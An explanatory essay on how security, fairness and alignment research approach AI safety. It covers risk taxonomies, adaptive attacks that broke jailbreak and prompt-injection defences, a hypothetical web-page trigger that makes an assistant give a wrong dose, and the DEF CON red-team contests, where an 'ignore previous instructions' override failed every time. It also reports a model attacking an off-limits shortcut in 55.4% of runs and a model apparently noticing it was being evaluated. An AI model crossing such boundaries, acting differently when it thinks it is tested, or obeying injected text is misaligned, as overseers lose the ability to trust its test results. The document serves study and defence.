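Later in 2021, Weidinger and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind organised such concerns into a taxonomy of 21 risks in six areas, marking each risk as observed or anticipated. Only one of the six areas, malicious uses, is mainly about people who set out to cause harm. The researchers left out superintelligence and other risks that they expected to depend on capabilities several years away, so the taxonomy did not cover much of the alignment tradition's work.

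A version of the taxonomy appeared at FAccT as *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022). *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review and database of AI risks, uses the taxonomy as an initial framework, partly because it and related papers were among the most cited in the review.

### What OpenAI's safety policies cover

OpenAI's policies on severe risks from its most capable models show how much of the taxonomy one developer has adopted. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote later to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The table compares both documents with the taxonomy's six areas.

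| Area of the taxonomy | Examples | Tracked in the 2025 framework? | Covered in the later framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes, insults, worse answers in some languages | No | No |
| Information hazards | Leaking a home address, revealing dangerous facts | Only knowledge that helps with weapons or cyberattacks | The same |
| Misinformation | Bad medical or legal advice | No | Only as part of a manipulation campaign |
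| Malicious uses | Fraud, disinformation, malicious code, surveillance | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | These, plus nuclear and radiological weapons and manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | Trusting a chatbot too much | No | Perhaps partly, under manipulation |
| Automation, access and environment | Worse jobs, energy use | No | No |

The gaps follow largely from OpenAI's criteria. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a plausible and measurable risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

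Discrimination generally doesn't meet these criteria. Employers could already discriminate with the tools available in 2021, and the damage tends to build up through many small decisions. The later framework has a lower threshold, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but the deaths or losses must come from a single incident. A system that gives slightly worse advice to millions of people might never meet that condition, however much harm it does in total.

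An earlier test version of OpenAI's framework had already assigned "mitigating bias, hallucination, and misuse" to other parts of the company's safety work, so bias was not dropped in 2025. In the 2025 version, OpenAI says it also deals with harms below the framework's threshold. It did remove persuasion that year, saying it would handle it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought the company might now regard persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators. Manipulation returned in the later framework, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand.

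Several of the missing subjects appear elsewhere in OpenAI's plans. Its public policy agenda of June 2026 puts jobs and deepfakes under "AI resilience" and energy under its own heading (OpenAI, 2026). The "Safety" heading covers the most capable models and young people, the only affected group named there.

The 2025 framework may not last much longer. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising it after a model called Astra neared the critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the framework and declared Astra the first model to reach that level.

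### Can an engineer build to it?

An engineer could accept everything fairness researchers say about harm and still not know which inputs to test, which outputs count as failures or how many failures are acceptable. Weidinger and colleagues list 21 risks, and Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is disputed, changes over time and varies from place to place. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) describes taxonomies of this kind as invaluable for mapping harms but "too broad for individual risk assessments". *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022), which shares several contributors with Weidinger's taxonomy, concedes that turning foreseen harms into rigorous tests is not straightforward. A security researcher can at least write down that a model must not explain how to make nerve gas, and then try to make it do so.

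One reply is that the engineer should write the specification for a particular use rather than for the model. *Risk Cards* gives the example of false statements, which may be high risk when someone asks for political information and low risk when someone is writing fiction. Security researchers already work similarly, since a threat model describes people and circumstances outside the program. Selbst and colleagues suggest drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social one, which doesn't require the engineer to model the whole of society. In the courtroom, that could mean testing the score together with the judges who use it.

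Another reply is to let the public help write the specification. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic trained one model on the rules that attracted enough agreement and another on rules its own staff had written. The two performed equally well, and the model with the public's rules showed slightly less bias on a standard test. Some people at the workshop worried that requiring agreement would favour majority views, even though the method is meant to include people whom developers overlook.

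An argument from the alignment tradition suggests that it is risky for engineers to leave affected groups out until somebody can say exactly what to measure. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied a system that maximises a score covering only some of the things a person cares about. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the system eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off, because it raises its score by sacrificing the things the score leaves out.

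Hadfield-Menell pointed out at the workshop that the mathematics stays the same if each group cares about a different thing. A group whose concern is left out of the score then ends up worse off than before, rather than merely missing out on the benefits. The proof treats the things people care about as independent of one another. Where two groups want similar things, improving the system for one may well help the other, so a group left out of the score is at risk of harm but not certain to be harmed.

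These replies work better for a court's risk score than for a general-purpose chatbot. The chatbot's developer would have to repeat the exercise for a huge number of uses, many of which nobody has thought of yet. Some critics also conclude that nobody should build the system, and that conclusion can't be turned into a specification.

### A worked example

Suppose that an assistant handles 100 million requests a day and fails once per million, or 100 times a day. A failure might be a dangerously wrong answer about a medicine. The example is invented, and so are its numbers. One language accounts for 2% of the requests but 40 of the failures:

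| | Requests a day | Failures a day | Failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one language | 2 million | 40 | 20 |
| All other languages | 98 million | 60 | 0.61 |
| Everyone | 100 million | 100 | 1 |

A request in that language is about 33 times as likely to fail as one in any other (20 ÷ 0.61). An engineer who watches only the overall rate might start with the other languages, where most of the failures occur. Halving those failures would cut the daily total to 70 but raise the ratio from 33 to about 65.

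A fairness researcher would first measure each language's failure rate, then start with the language that has the highest. Lowering that rate to match the others would cut the language's failures from 40 a day to about one, and the total to about 61. Here the fairer repair also prevents more failures, but that depends on the numbers. If the language made up only 0.02% of requests and failed at the same high rate, it would produce two failures every five days. Fixing them all would barely change the overall rate.

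The fairness researcher would then ask who these people are and how a failure harms them. Perhaps they rely on the assistant because no nearby doctor speaks their language. Some may have switched to English after too many bad answers, and Weidinger and colleagues warn that switching can hide this kind of problem. The remedy might be better training data, testing by native speakers, or a human interpreter for medical questions until the model improves.

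A security researcher would look for an input that makes the assistant fail on demand. An attacker who finds such a trigger and uses it 1,000 times gets 1,000 failures, ten times the normal daily total, even if no ordinary user would type it. The researcher would therefore measure how hard triggers are to find and whether they keep working, and would fix them first. The harm depends on who receives the answer. A wrong answer sent only to the attacker may hurt nobody, but a trigger hidden in a web page could make the assistant give other people the wrong dose.

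An alignment researcher might ask whether the failures share a cause, such as training that rewards confident answers over correct ones, because that cause could do more damage in a more capable system.

The repairs can also interfere with each other. To block the trigger, the developer might add a filter that refuses suspicious requests. If the filter was trained on little text in the one language, it may refuse more harmless questions in that language, much as software for detecting toxic language has wrongly flagged African-American English more often than other English. The filter would stop the attacker from using the trigger, but speakers of that language would get even fewer useful answers.

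## What counts as success in each tradition

Security and fairness researchers would repair different failures first, and they also disagree about when a repair has worked. Security researchers succeed when they break a defence, and a defence succeeds only if it withstands determined attackers who know how it works. Fairness researchers succeed when the gap between groups shrinks, or when a company, court or legislature changes what it does.

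### Three rounds of broken defences

Security researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. How much a low rate means depends on the attacks. In a static test, researchers reuse a fixed list of known attacks, and a developer can train a model to resist exactly those. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to beat it.

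In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine image defences from papers at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, each under the threat model its designers had chosen. They beat seven, six completely and one partly. Both survivors relied on training with altered images. The stronger one classified 47% of altered images correctly, on a dataset where an ordinary network gets about 95% of unaltered images right, but it counted as a survivor because its designers had not claimed more than that.

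In 2017 almost nobody tested a new defence with adaptive attacks. About a third of designers did so in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen of the newer defences from leading conferences and got past them all. Designers had often copied an attack that worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues contacted every team before submitting their paper, and every team that replied agreed the attacks worked.

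Many designers of defences for language models went back to static tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues broke all 12, most of them with success rates above 90%. Attacks on one defence succeeded 2% of the time in a static test and 96% in theirs. Another defence relied partly on attackers not knowing how it worked, but attacks succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it.

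None of the three groups picked defences at random, so the tallies don't show what share of all defences would fail. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether someone could break a defence, not how hard it would be. Their 96% rate is therefore little guide to how many casual users would get through. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks, which is what Apruzzese and colleagues valued in inexpensive defences. But a designer who reports a 2% rate has usually claimed to stop more than unsophisticated attacks, and the tallies are a strong reason not to believe such a claim until independent experts have tried to break the defence.

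### Why failed attacks prove so little

A defence is robust if it stops every input that the threat model lets an attacker submit. One input that gets through refutes a claim of robustness. Proving the claim would require showing that no input gets through, and there are too many to test them all.

Failed attacks provide some evidence that a defense works. Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts with one method and every attempt fails. If the method worked 0.1% of the time, there would be only about a 5% chance of this result, so its true success rate is probably below 0.1%. But this result applies only to the method they used, and an attacker can switch to another. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

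A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has tried. Cryptographers define security against every attacker with a limited amount of computing power, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* left out two defences that came with proofs. A proof about images typically covers all changes up to a certain size. It is hard to see how anyone would define a comparable set of all the ways to ask for help with a crime.

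People also have to agree on what counts as a break. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, a security researcher claimed soon after the model's release in June 2026 to have got past its safety controls. Anthropic replied that the demonstration did not bypass its safety filters. Someone who counts any unwanted answer as a success will report a higher success rate than someone who counts only a bypassed filter. Researchers often use another AI model to count successes, but attackers can fool that model too, so Nasr and colleagues checked theirs by hand.

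Alignment researchers face the same asymmetry when they test whether a model will misbehave without an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models worked on extremely hard hacking problems with an off-limits shortcut planted nearby. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

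Astra may also have detected some of the tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that at one setting the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 41.1% of samples. Partly for that reason, Apollo thought low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. Researchers who attacked image classifiers did not have this problem, because an image classifier can't distinguish a test from real use.

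### Smaller disparities and changed decisions

Fairness researchers often try to reduce a disparity, a difference between groups in how often a system fails or harms them. They may also count it as success when a legislature changes the law, an agency decides not to use a system, or a company changes a product, as companies did after the 2018 Gender Shades audit of face-analysis software. These results fit the community's interests. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers and found that AI ethics researchers had long worked on injustice and tangible harms, while AI safety researchers mostly tried to anticipate risks from new capabilities. It is harder to credit a new law to one study than a broken defence to one attack, since many people push for a law and legislators have their own reasons for passing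 it.

A disparity is easier to measure, but researchers first have to choose which errors to compare. Suppose a court uses a program that rates each defendant as high-risk or low-risk, and everyone later learns who committed another offence. Three measures describe its errors:

- The false positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the program nevertheless rates high-risk.
- The false negative rate is the share of people who do reoffend whom the program rates low-risk.
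- Precision is the share of high-risk ratings that turn out to be correct.

The base rate is the share of a group that reoffends, whatever the program predicts.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score, using records from Broward County, Florida. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) reports that in those data, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend had been rated high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had not been rated high-risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased. Other researchers replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate, which is a standard test of fairness in psychology. Chouldechova showed that both findings were correct and that the second finding largely explained the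 first.

### Why the three measures cannot all be equal

Her result takes only a few steps of arithmetic. Let N be the number of people in a group, p its base rate, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. N × p people reoffend, and the program catches all but the share FNR of them:

correct high-risk ratings = N × p × (1 − FNR)

Precision fixes how many wrong high-risk ratings go with each correct one. At a precision of 0.8, for instance, there is one wrong rating for every four correct ones. In general:

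wrong high-risk ratings = N × p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − precision) / precision

Dividing by the N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, only the term p / (1 − p) can differ between them. It does differ when the base rates differ, and then so do the false positive rates. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, with a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both:

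| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct high-risk ratings | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong high-risk ratings | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8 | 160 ÷ 200 = 0.8 |
| False negative rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2 | 40 ÷ 200 = 0.2 |
| False positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 0.20 | 40 ÷ 800 = 0.05 |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely as those in group B to get a high-risk rating. The court could equalize the false positive rates by wrongly rating 160 people in group B as high-risk instead of 40. Then only half of group B's high-risk ratings would be correct, and a judge would have to read the same rating differently depending on the defendant's group.

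All three measures can be equal if the program never gives a wrong high-risk rating, since the false positive rate is then zero in both groups. They can also be equal if all its high-risk ratings are wrong, which would make the program useless. Neither exception applies to real risk scores, because some of their high-risk ratings are right and some are wrong.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, independently proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. Suppose that 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score, in both groups. The average score in each group then equals its base rate. Suppose also that people who do not reoffend have the same average score, x, in both groups, and that people who do reoffend have the same average score, y. For each group:

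p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

If p differs between the groups, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means the score predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly.

Neither result rules out small disparities. If group B's base rate were 0.45 instead of 0.2, its false positive rate in the example would be about 0.16, not far from group A's 0.20. The recorded base rates may also be wrong, because police records include only the offences the police found out about. Still, a fairness researcher has to decide which disparity to tolerate, whereas a security researcher can at least aim for an attack success rate of zero.

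For Chouldechova, that decision depends on what the court does with the rating. If a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty, the average difference in penalty between people in the two groups who would not reoffend is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With the COMPAS figures, if a court jailed everyone rated high-risk and nobody else, a Black defendant who would not reoffend would be about twice as likely to go to jail as a white one. If a high-risk rating brings help instead, the people the program misses lose out. She thinks courts should sometimes balance the error rates even if that means giving up predictive fairness.

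A smaller disparity is not always an improvement, because a developer can close the gap by making the system worse for the group it served best. Reports of a disparity should therefore include each group's error rate.

### From risk scores to chatbots

Most of a chatbot's answers can't be checked against later events, so researchers test for bias in other ways. Each question in BBQ, which OpenAI used in its 2025 safety report on ChatGPT agent, describes a situation involving people from different social groups. Ambiguous versions leave out the information needed to answer, so they show whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The Discrim-Eval test asks a model to decide on matters such as a loan or an organ transplant and varies the person's age, gender or race.

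A single bias score counts a stereotype in a news summary and a biased medical decision equally. *HALF* (2025) tries to correct this by weighting failures in the most serious uses three times as heavily as those in the mildest uses, which include general-purpose chatbots. The weights are a judgement and may undervalue small harms that add up across a chatbot's many users.

It is also unclear how a developer's training choices affect the people the finished product serves. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) therefore recommends that developers test for unfairness and publish information about whom they serve, and it prioritizes these steps over rules that require a particular fair outcome.

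### What developers reported in 2026

Developers publish most of their results in system cards, safety reports that accompany a new model. OpenAI's jailbreak tests changed considerably in less than a year. For GPT-5.2, in December 2025, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks from an academic collection into forbidden requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, describes simulated attackers that adapt to the model's answers during the conversation.

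The September Astra card includes both static and adaptive tests. Half the prompts in the static test came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra. In the adaptive test, the attacker gets n attempts and Astra passes only if it withstands all of them, which is close to the worst-case standard. OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests without the extra filters that protect the public product, so the tests measure the model's training, not how hard it is for a customer to get dangerous help.

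The card's figures for prompt injection differ considerably depending on how OpenAI and its partner counted. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. That is an average over single queries, so it doesn't measure what a persistent attacker can do. The security company Gray Swan estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks differed, so the two results don't conflict. But Gray Swan's attacks came from contests held months before Astra's release, so its estimate leaves out attacks that people might design against Astra in particular. Attacks designed for a specific target broke all 12 defences in 2025.

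In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for the related model Fable 5.1. It did not claim that no such jailbreak exists, which a failure to find one would not prove. The statement does not cover less severe jailbreaks, and readers need to know how hard the testers looked in order to interpret it.

The GPT-5.6 card gives much less attention to bias than to jailbreaks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on many different requests. The card's section on bias fits on one page of a document with at least 79, and it contains one test, the First-Person Fairness Evaluation. OpenAI developed it to check whether a chatbot answers people differently when their names suggest different groups. Even a perfect result would not show whether the model ranks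 job applicants fairly or how it affects people who never use it.

Anthropic tests for bias as part of its standard safety evaluations, under the heading "bias and integrity". In June 2026 it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 performed similarly to its earlier models in this area. Such a comparison can show that a new model has got worse, but by itself it doesn't show how large the remaining disparities are or whom they disadvantage.

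xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) organises its safety tests around malicious use and loss of control, which correspond roughly to the concerns of the security and alignment traditions. Discrimination has no heading of its own at that level.

### Safetywashing

A model can also get a better safety score simply because it is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting an advance in capability as an advance in safety. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, an organisation in the alignment tradition.

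Ren and colleagues collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They combined these into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum that best captured the differences between models. This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%.

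| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, with the needed information | Answering correctly | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
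| BBQ, ambiguous | Not relying on stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The charge therefore applies more to the alignment tradition's benchmarks than to the fairness tradition's. The main exception is the version of BBQ that supplies the information needed to answer the questions. It was intended as a comparison for the ambiguous version, but Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind reported results on it as a measure of safety.

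Alignment researchers worry that a model's abilities will carry over to unfamiliar situations while its good intentions do not. They answer that this danger would remain even if both improved together in ordinary tests. Ren and colleagues reply that, if so, current alignment benchmarks fail to measure the cases that matter. This is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the worry is mistaken.

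An improvement can still be useful when the correlation is high. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine benefits from a true answer whether safety research or a larger model produced it. The correlation alone doesn't establish the cause, because the companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training.

Later work suggests that the pattern depends on which models researchers compare. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) first found a correlation of −0.44 between capability and results on a misalignment test across 21 models. When newer models brought the total to 40, the correlation was −0.16, though the margin of error still included −0.44. Models from different organisations often had similar capability scores, but their safety scores differed more than they should have if capability determined safety. In one jailbreak test, half of the 22 models refused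 every request, so the test could no longer distinguish between those models.

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark based on human rights, gives a fairness researcher further reason to doubt that capability will be enough to avoid harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but its average score for avoiding harm was slightly lower. Avoiding social harm was the weakest of six scores for 11 of the 15 models.

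A safety test that measured only chance would have a low correlation with capability, so a low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked models in the same order, using 56 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks generally did, but benchmarks for refusal and bias often ranked models differently, with correlations near or below zero. The researchers don't take this as a sign of bad design, since "bias" may cover several unrelated things. If so, a developer who reports one bias score has measured only one of them. A different benchmark with the same label might have ranked another company's model first.

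## Red teaming: one term, several practices

In red teaming, testers probe a system as an opponent or a difficult user would, hoping to find its failures before others do. They change their approach as they learn how the system reacts, whereas a benchmark uses questions written in advance. The practice began in the armed forces and reached AI through computer security. Each field that adopted it decided for itself who plays the opponent, what they may attack and what happens to the findings.

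### From war games to chatbots

In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a "red team" played the Soviet Union. The red team's players were on the American side, and they tested American strategy so that planners could fix its weaknesses. After the intelligence failures before the September 2001 attacks, the Pentagon created formal red team units, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to question assumptions. Some red team exercises involve no enemy. In a pre-mortem, for example, people suppose that a plan has failed and try to work out why.

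The National Security Agency brought red teams to computing in the 1980s. Independent evaluators acted as attackers against classified systems and reported the weaknesses that needed fixing. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to do similar work. Many people with the right skills were hackers, whom companies had more often threatened than paid. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) describes how hackers gradually became respectable professionals. In 1998 the US Senate invited members of the hacker collective L0pht to testify about computer security.

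A modern security red team may attack a client's network, send its employees fake emails and try to walk into its offices. The team and the client first agree on rules of engagement, which set out what the team may attack, by what methods, and with what legal protection. The team then reports to the client, who is responsible for the repairs. Singh and colleagues distinguish red teaming from penetration testing, a narrower search for ways to break into a system, because a red team also examines the organisation's people and procedures. One practitioner told them that his job had been to persuade people that they needed a risk assessment, not to attack models.

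Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018 and extended its work from security flaws to offensive and false output. Hyrum Anderson, who later co-wrote *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, led the team from 2020. In 2022, three other developers each used the term for a different procedure. DeepMind had one language model write questions that would make another misbehave, OpenAI asked outside experts to probe its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic paid crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot. In each case, the testers mainly examined the system's output. Developers use such findings to retrain a model, improve its filters or write a public report.

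Social media companies had already spent years deciding which content was unacceptable. They asked users to flag posts, hired contractors to review them, and set up "trust and safety" departments to write the rules. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) points out that AI red teams look for much the same things as content moderators, including hate speech, harassment, self-harm and child abuse. However, a chatbot's developer has to judge what its own product has written rather than what users have posted.

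### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports on 324 people in the United States who attacked Anthropic's chatbots. Anthropic recruited nearly all of them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and paid those workers $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. Anthropic told them to "make the AI behave badly" on a topic of their choice. At each turn the chatbot offered two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. After each conversation, the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

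The workers made 38,961 attacks. Anthropic used their choices from conversations with one version of the chatbot to train a model that scored replies for harmlessness, and then used the scores in two ways. In the first, the chatbot wrote 16 replies and showed only the two with the best scores. This version was the hardest to attack, often because it was evasive. The second was reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the largest model trained this way was harder to attack than the smaller ones. A chatbot given only examples of good behaviour in its instructions was no harder to attack than one without them. The same examples had worked well in Anthropic's earlier static tests, so the crowdworkers found a weakness that those tests had missed.

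Ganguli and colleagues considered harm complex and subjective, so they did not define "harmful" and let the workers decide what counted. To measure agreement, they had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations and calculated Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 if raters always agree and about 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure. In computer security, by contrast, testers trying to steal a password seldom disagree about whether they succeeded.

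The results also depend on what the workers thought of trying. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks. Some reused a template, asking for insulting names for one group after another, which made sense for people who were paid by the task. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had learned some Python. Anthropic's staff found that a chatbot would misbehave if they asked it to play a malevolent character, but the published data cont
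ains no attacks of this kind. When a worker got instructions for making a drug, Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether the worker knew enough chemistry to judge the instructions.

### The DEF CON contests

In 2022, visitors to DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference, could try image generators at a stand run by AI Village, a group interested in both machine learning and security. Some tested the models for racial and gender bias. Sven Cattell, the group's founder, showed them 1,000 generated pictures of "surgeons" and 1,000 of "nurses" to make the bias obvious. He describes how he turned this into a public contest in AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*.

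DEF CON was wary of an event where people would deliberately produce hate speech, and the organisers used Anthropic's paper to explain the idea. After ChatGPT's release, developers faced so much public criticism that they lost interest, and by the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel the event. Austin Carson of the nonprofit SeedAI revived the plan, and White House support helped bring in the companies. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, took charge of designing the challenges. Her team and AI Village had already run a contest to find algorithmic bias at DEF CON in 2021, according to NVIDIA's *Strength in Numbers*.

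In a contest in August 2023, 2,244 people tested eight language models from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The contest used the capture-the-flag format, in which players earn points for solving challenges of their choice. KQED reported that players earned 20 points for getting a model to make a false claim about a political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group. The organisers linked each of the 21 challenges to a principle in the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, such as privacy or protection from algorithmic discrimination.

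The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 17,469 conversations. Players submitted 6,384 entries for grading, and graders accepted 2,702, or about 42%. The table combines conversation counts from the slides with acceptance rates from ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*.

| Challenge | Conversations | Share of submissions accepted |
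|---|---|---|
| Make the model do faulty arithmetic | 1,668 | 76% |
| Make it describe an invented place as real | 1,069 | 61% |
| Make it misstate or invent a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Show that it overcorrects for a minority group | 191 | 40% |
| Make it say that some group is less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Make it excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

Players submitted only the conversations they thought had worked, so these percentages are not attack success rates in the usual sense. A low rate may mean that the model resisted well or that players and graders disagreed about what counted. At a trial event at Howard University, Cattell could not grade several submissions because he lacked the necessary cultural background.

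The most popular challenge, with 2,350 conversations, was to extract a hidden credit card number. Together with the challenges to produce faulty arithmetic and to gain administrator rights on a fictional company's network, it accounted for 31% of all conversations. The three challenges about stereotypes, the value of groups and overcorrection together made up less than 10%. An audience of hackers may have found it more fun to look for a secret number, and success is certainly easier to recognize there than in a challenge about bias.

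Old tricks often failed, and telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 tries. Players did better by asking questions that assumed something false. When one asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the economy, the chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore, although Qatar is not a significant producer. Chowdhury concluded that developers should perhaps worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots that confirm users' false beliefs.

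The contest could not show which company's model was safest. The published data do not name the vendors, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) quotes the organisers' warning that the systems were not equivalent. Some were research models with little safety training, while others had additional safety layers.

AI Village changed the task for DEF CON 2024. It asked participants to find flaws missing from the model card, the document in which a developer describes what a model should do and how well it performs. The aim was to find major flaws instead of one-off jailbreaks, according to *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a participant's account from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) described this second contest as less flashy and more procedural.

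### Microsoft and other company programmes

By January 2025, Microsoft had red-teamed more than 100 generative AI products. That number shows how widely the company uses the practice, but it does not measure how much safer the products became. The team's report, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), describes attacks on "end-to-end systems", meaning a model together with the software around it. The team uses the same scheme of threat models for security and safety risks. It also acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current AI red teaming works.

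The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an earlier project in which Microsoft tested GPT-4 before building it into Bing Chat. More than 20 employees, with backgrounds ranging from law and policy to security and responsible AI, first looked for as many problems as they could in the model without Microsoft's safeguards. Later, more than 50 employees tested Bing Chat with its safeguards switched on. They worked in weekly rounds and passed their results to colleagues who measured how common each problem was or worked on fixing it. The second group started with a list of known risks but still found new ones, which supports Microsoft's view that testing the model alone is not enough. Even so, in February 2023 a New York Times journalist published a conversation with the chatbot that had left him "deeply unsettled".

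Other companies have relied more on outsiders. OpenAI recruited 41 specialists to test GPT-4, in subjects including fairness, alignment, trust and safety, cybersecurity and chemistry. In 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, whom it taught to jailbreak its models, to find out whether a model could help somebody cause biological harm. An attacker would need accurate information at many steps, so one alarming answer was not enough to show this, whereas a single offensive reply could count as a complete success in Anthropic's crowdworker study.

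The table shows which features of the crowdworker study, the 2023 contest and Microsoft's programme were already established in each field, though the organisers did not always say whom they were copying.

| | Security | Fairness work | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Testers who play the opponent and adapt to each reply | Attention to discrimination, a survey of testers' backgrounds | Some of the labels for harmful content, warnings and support for workers |
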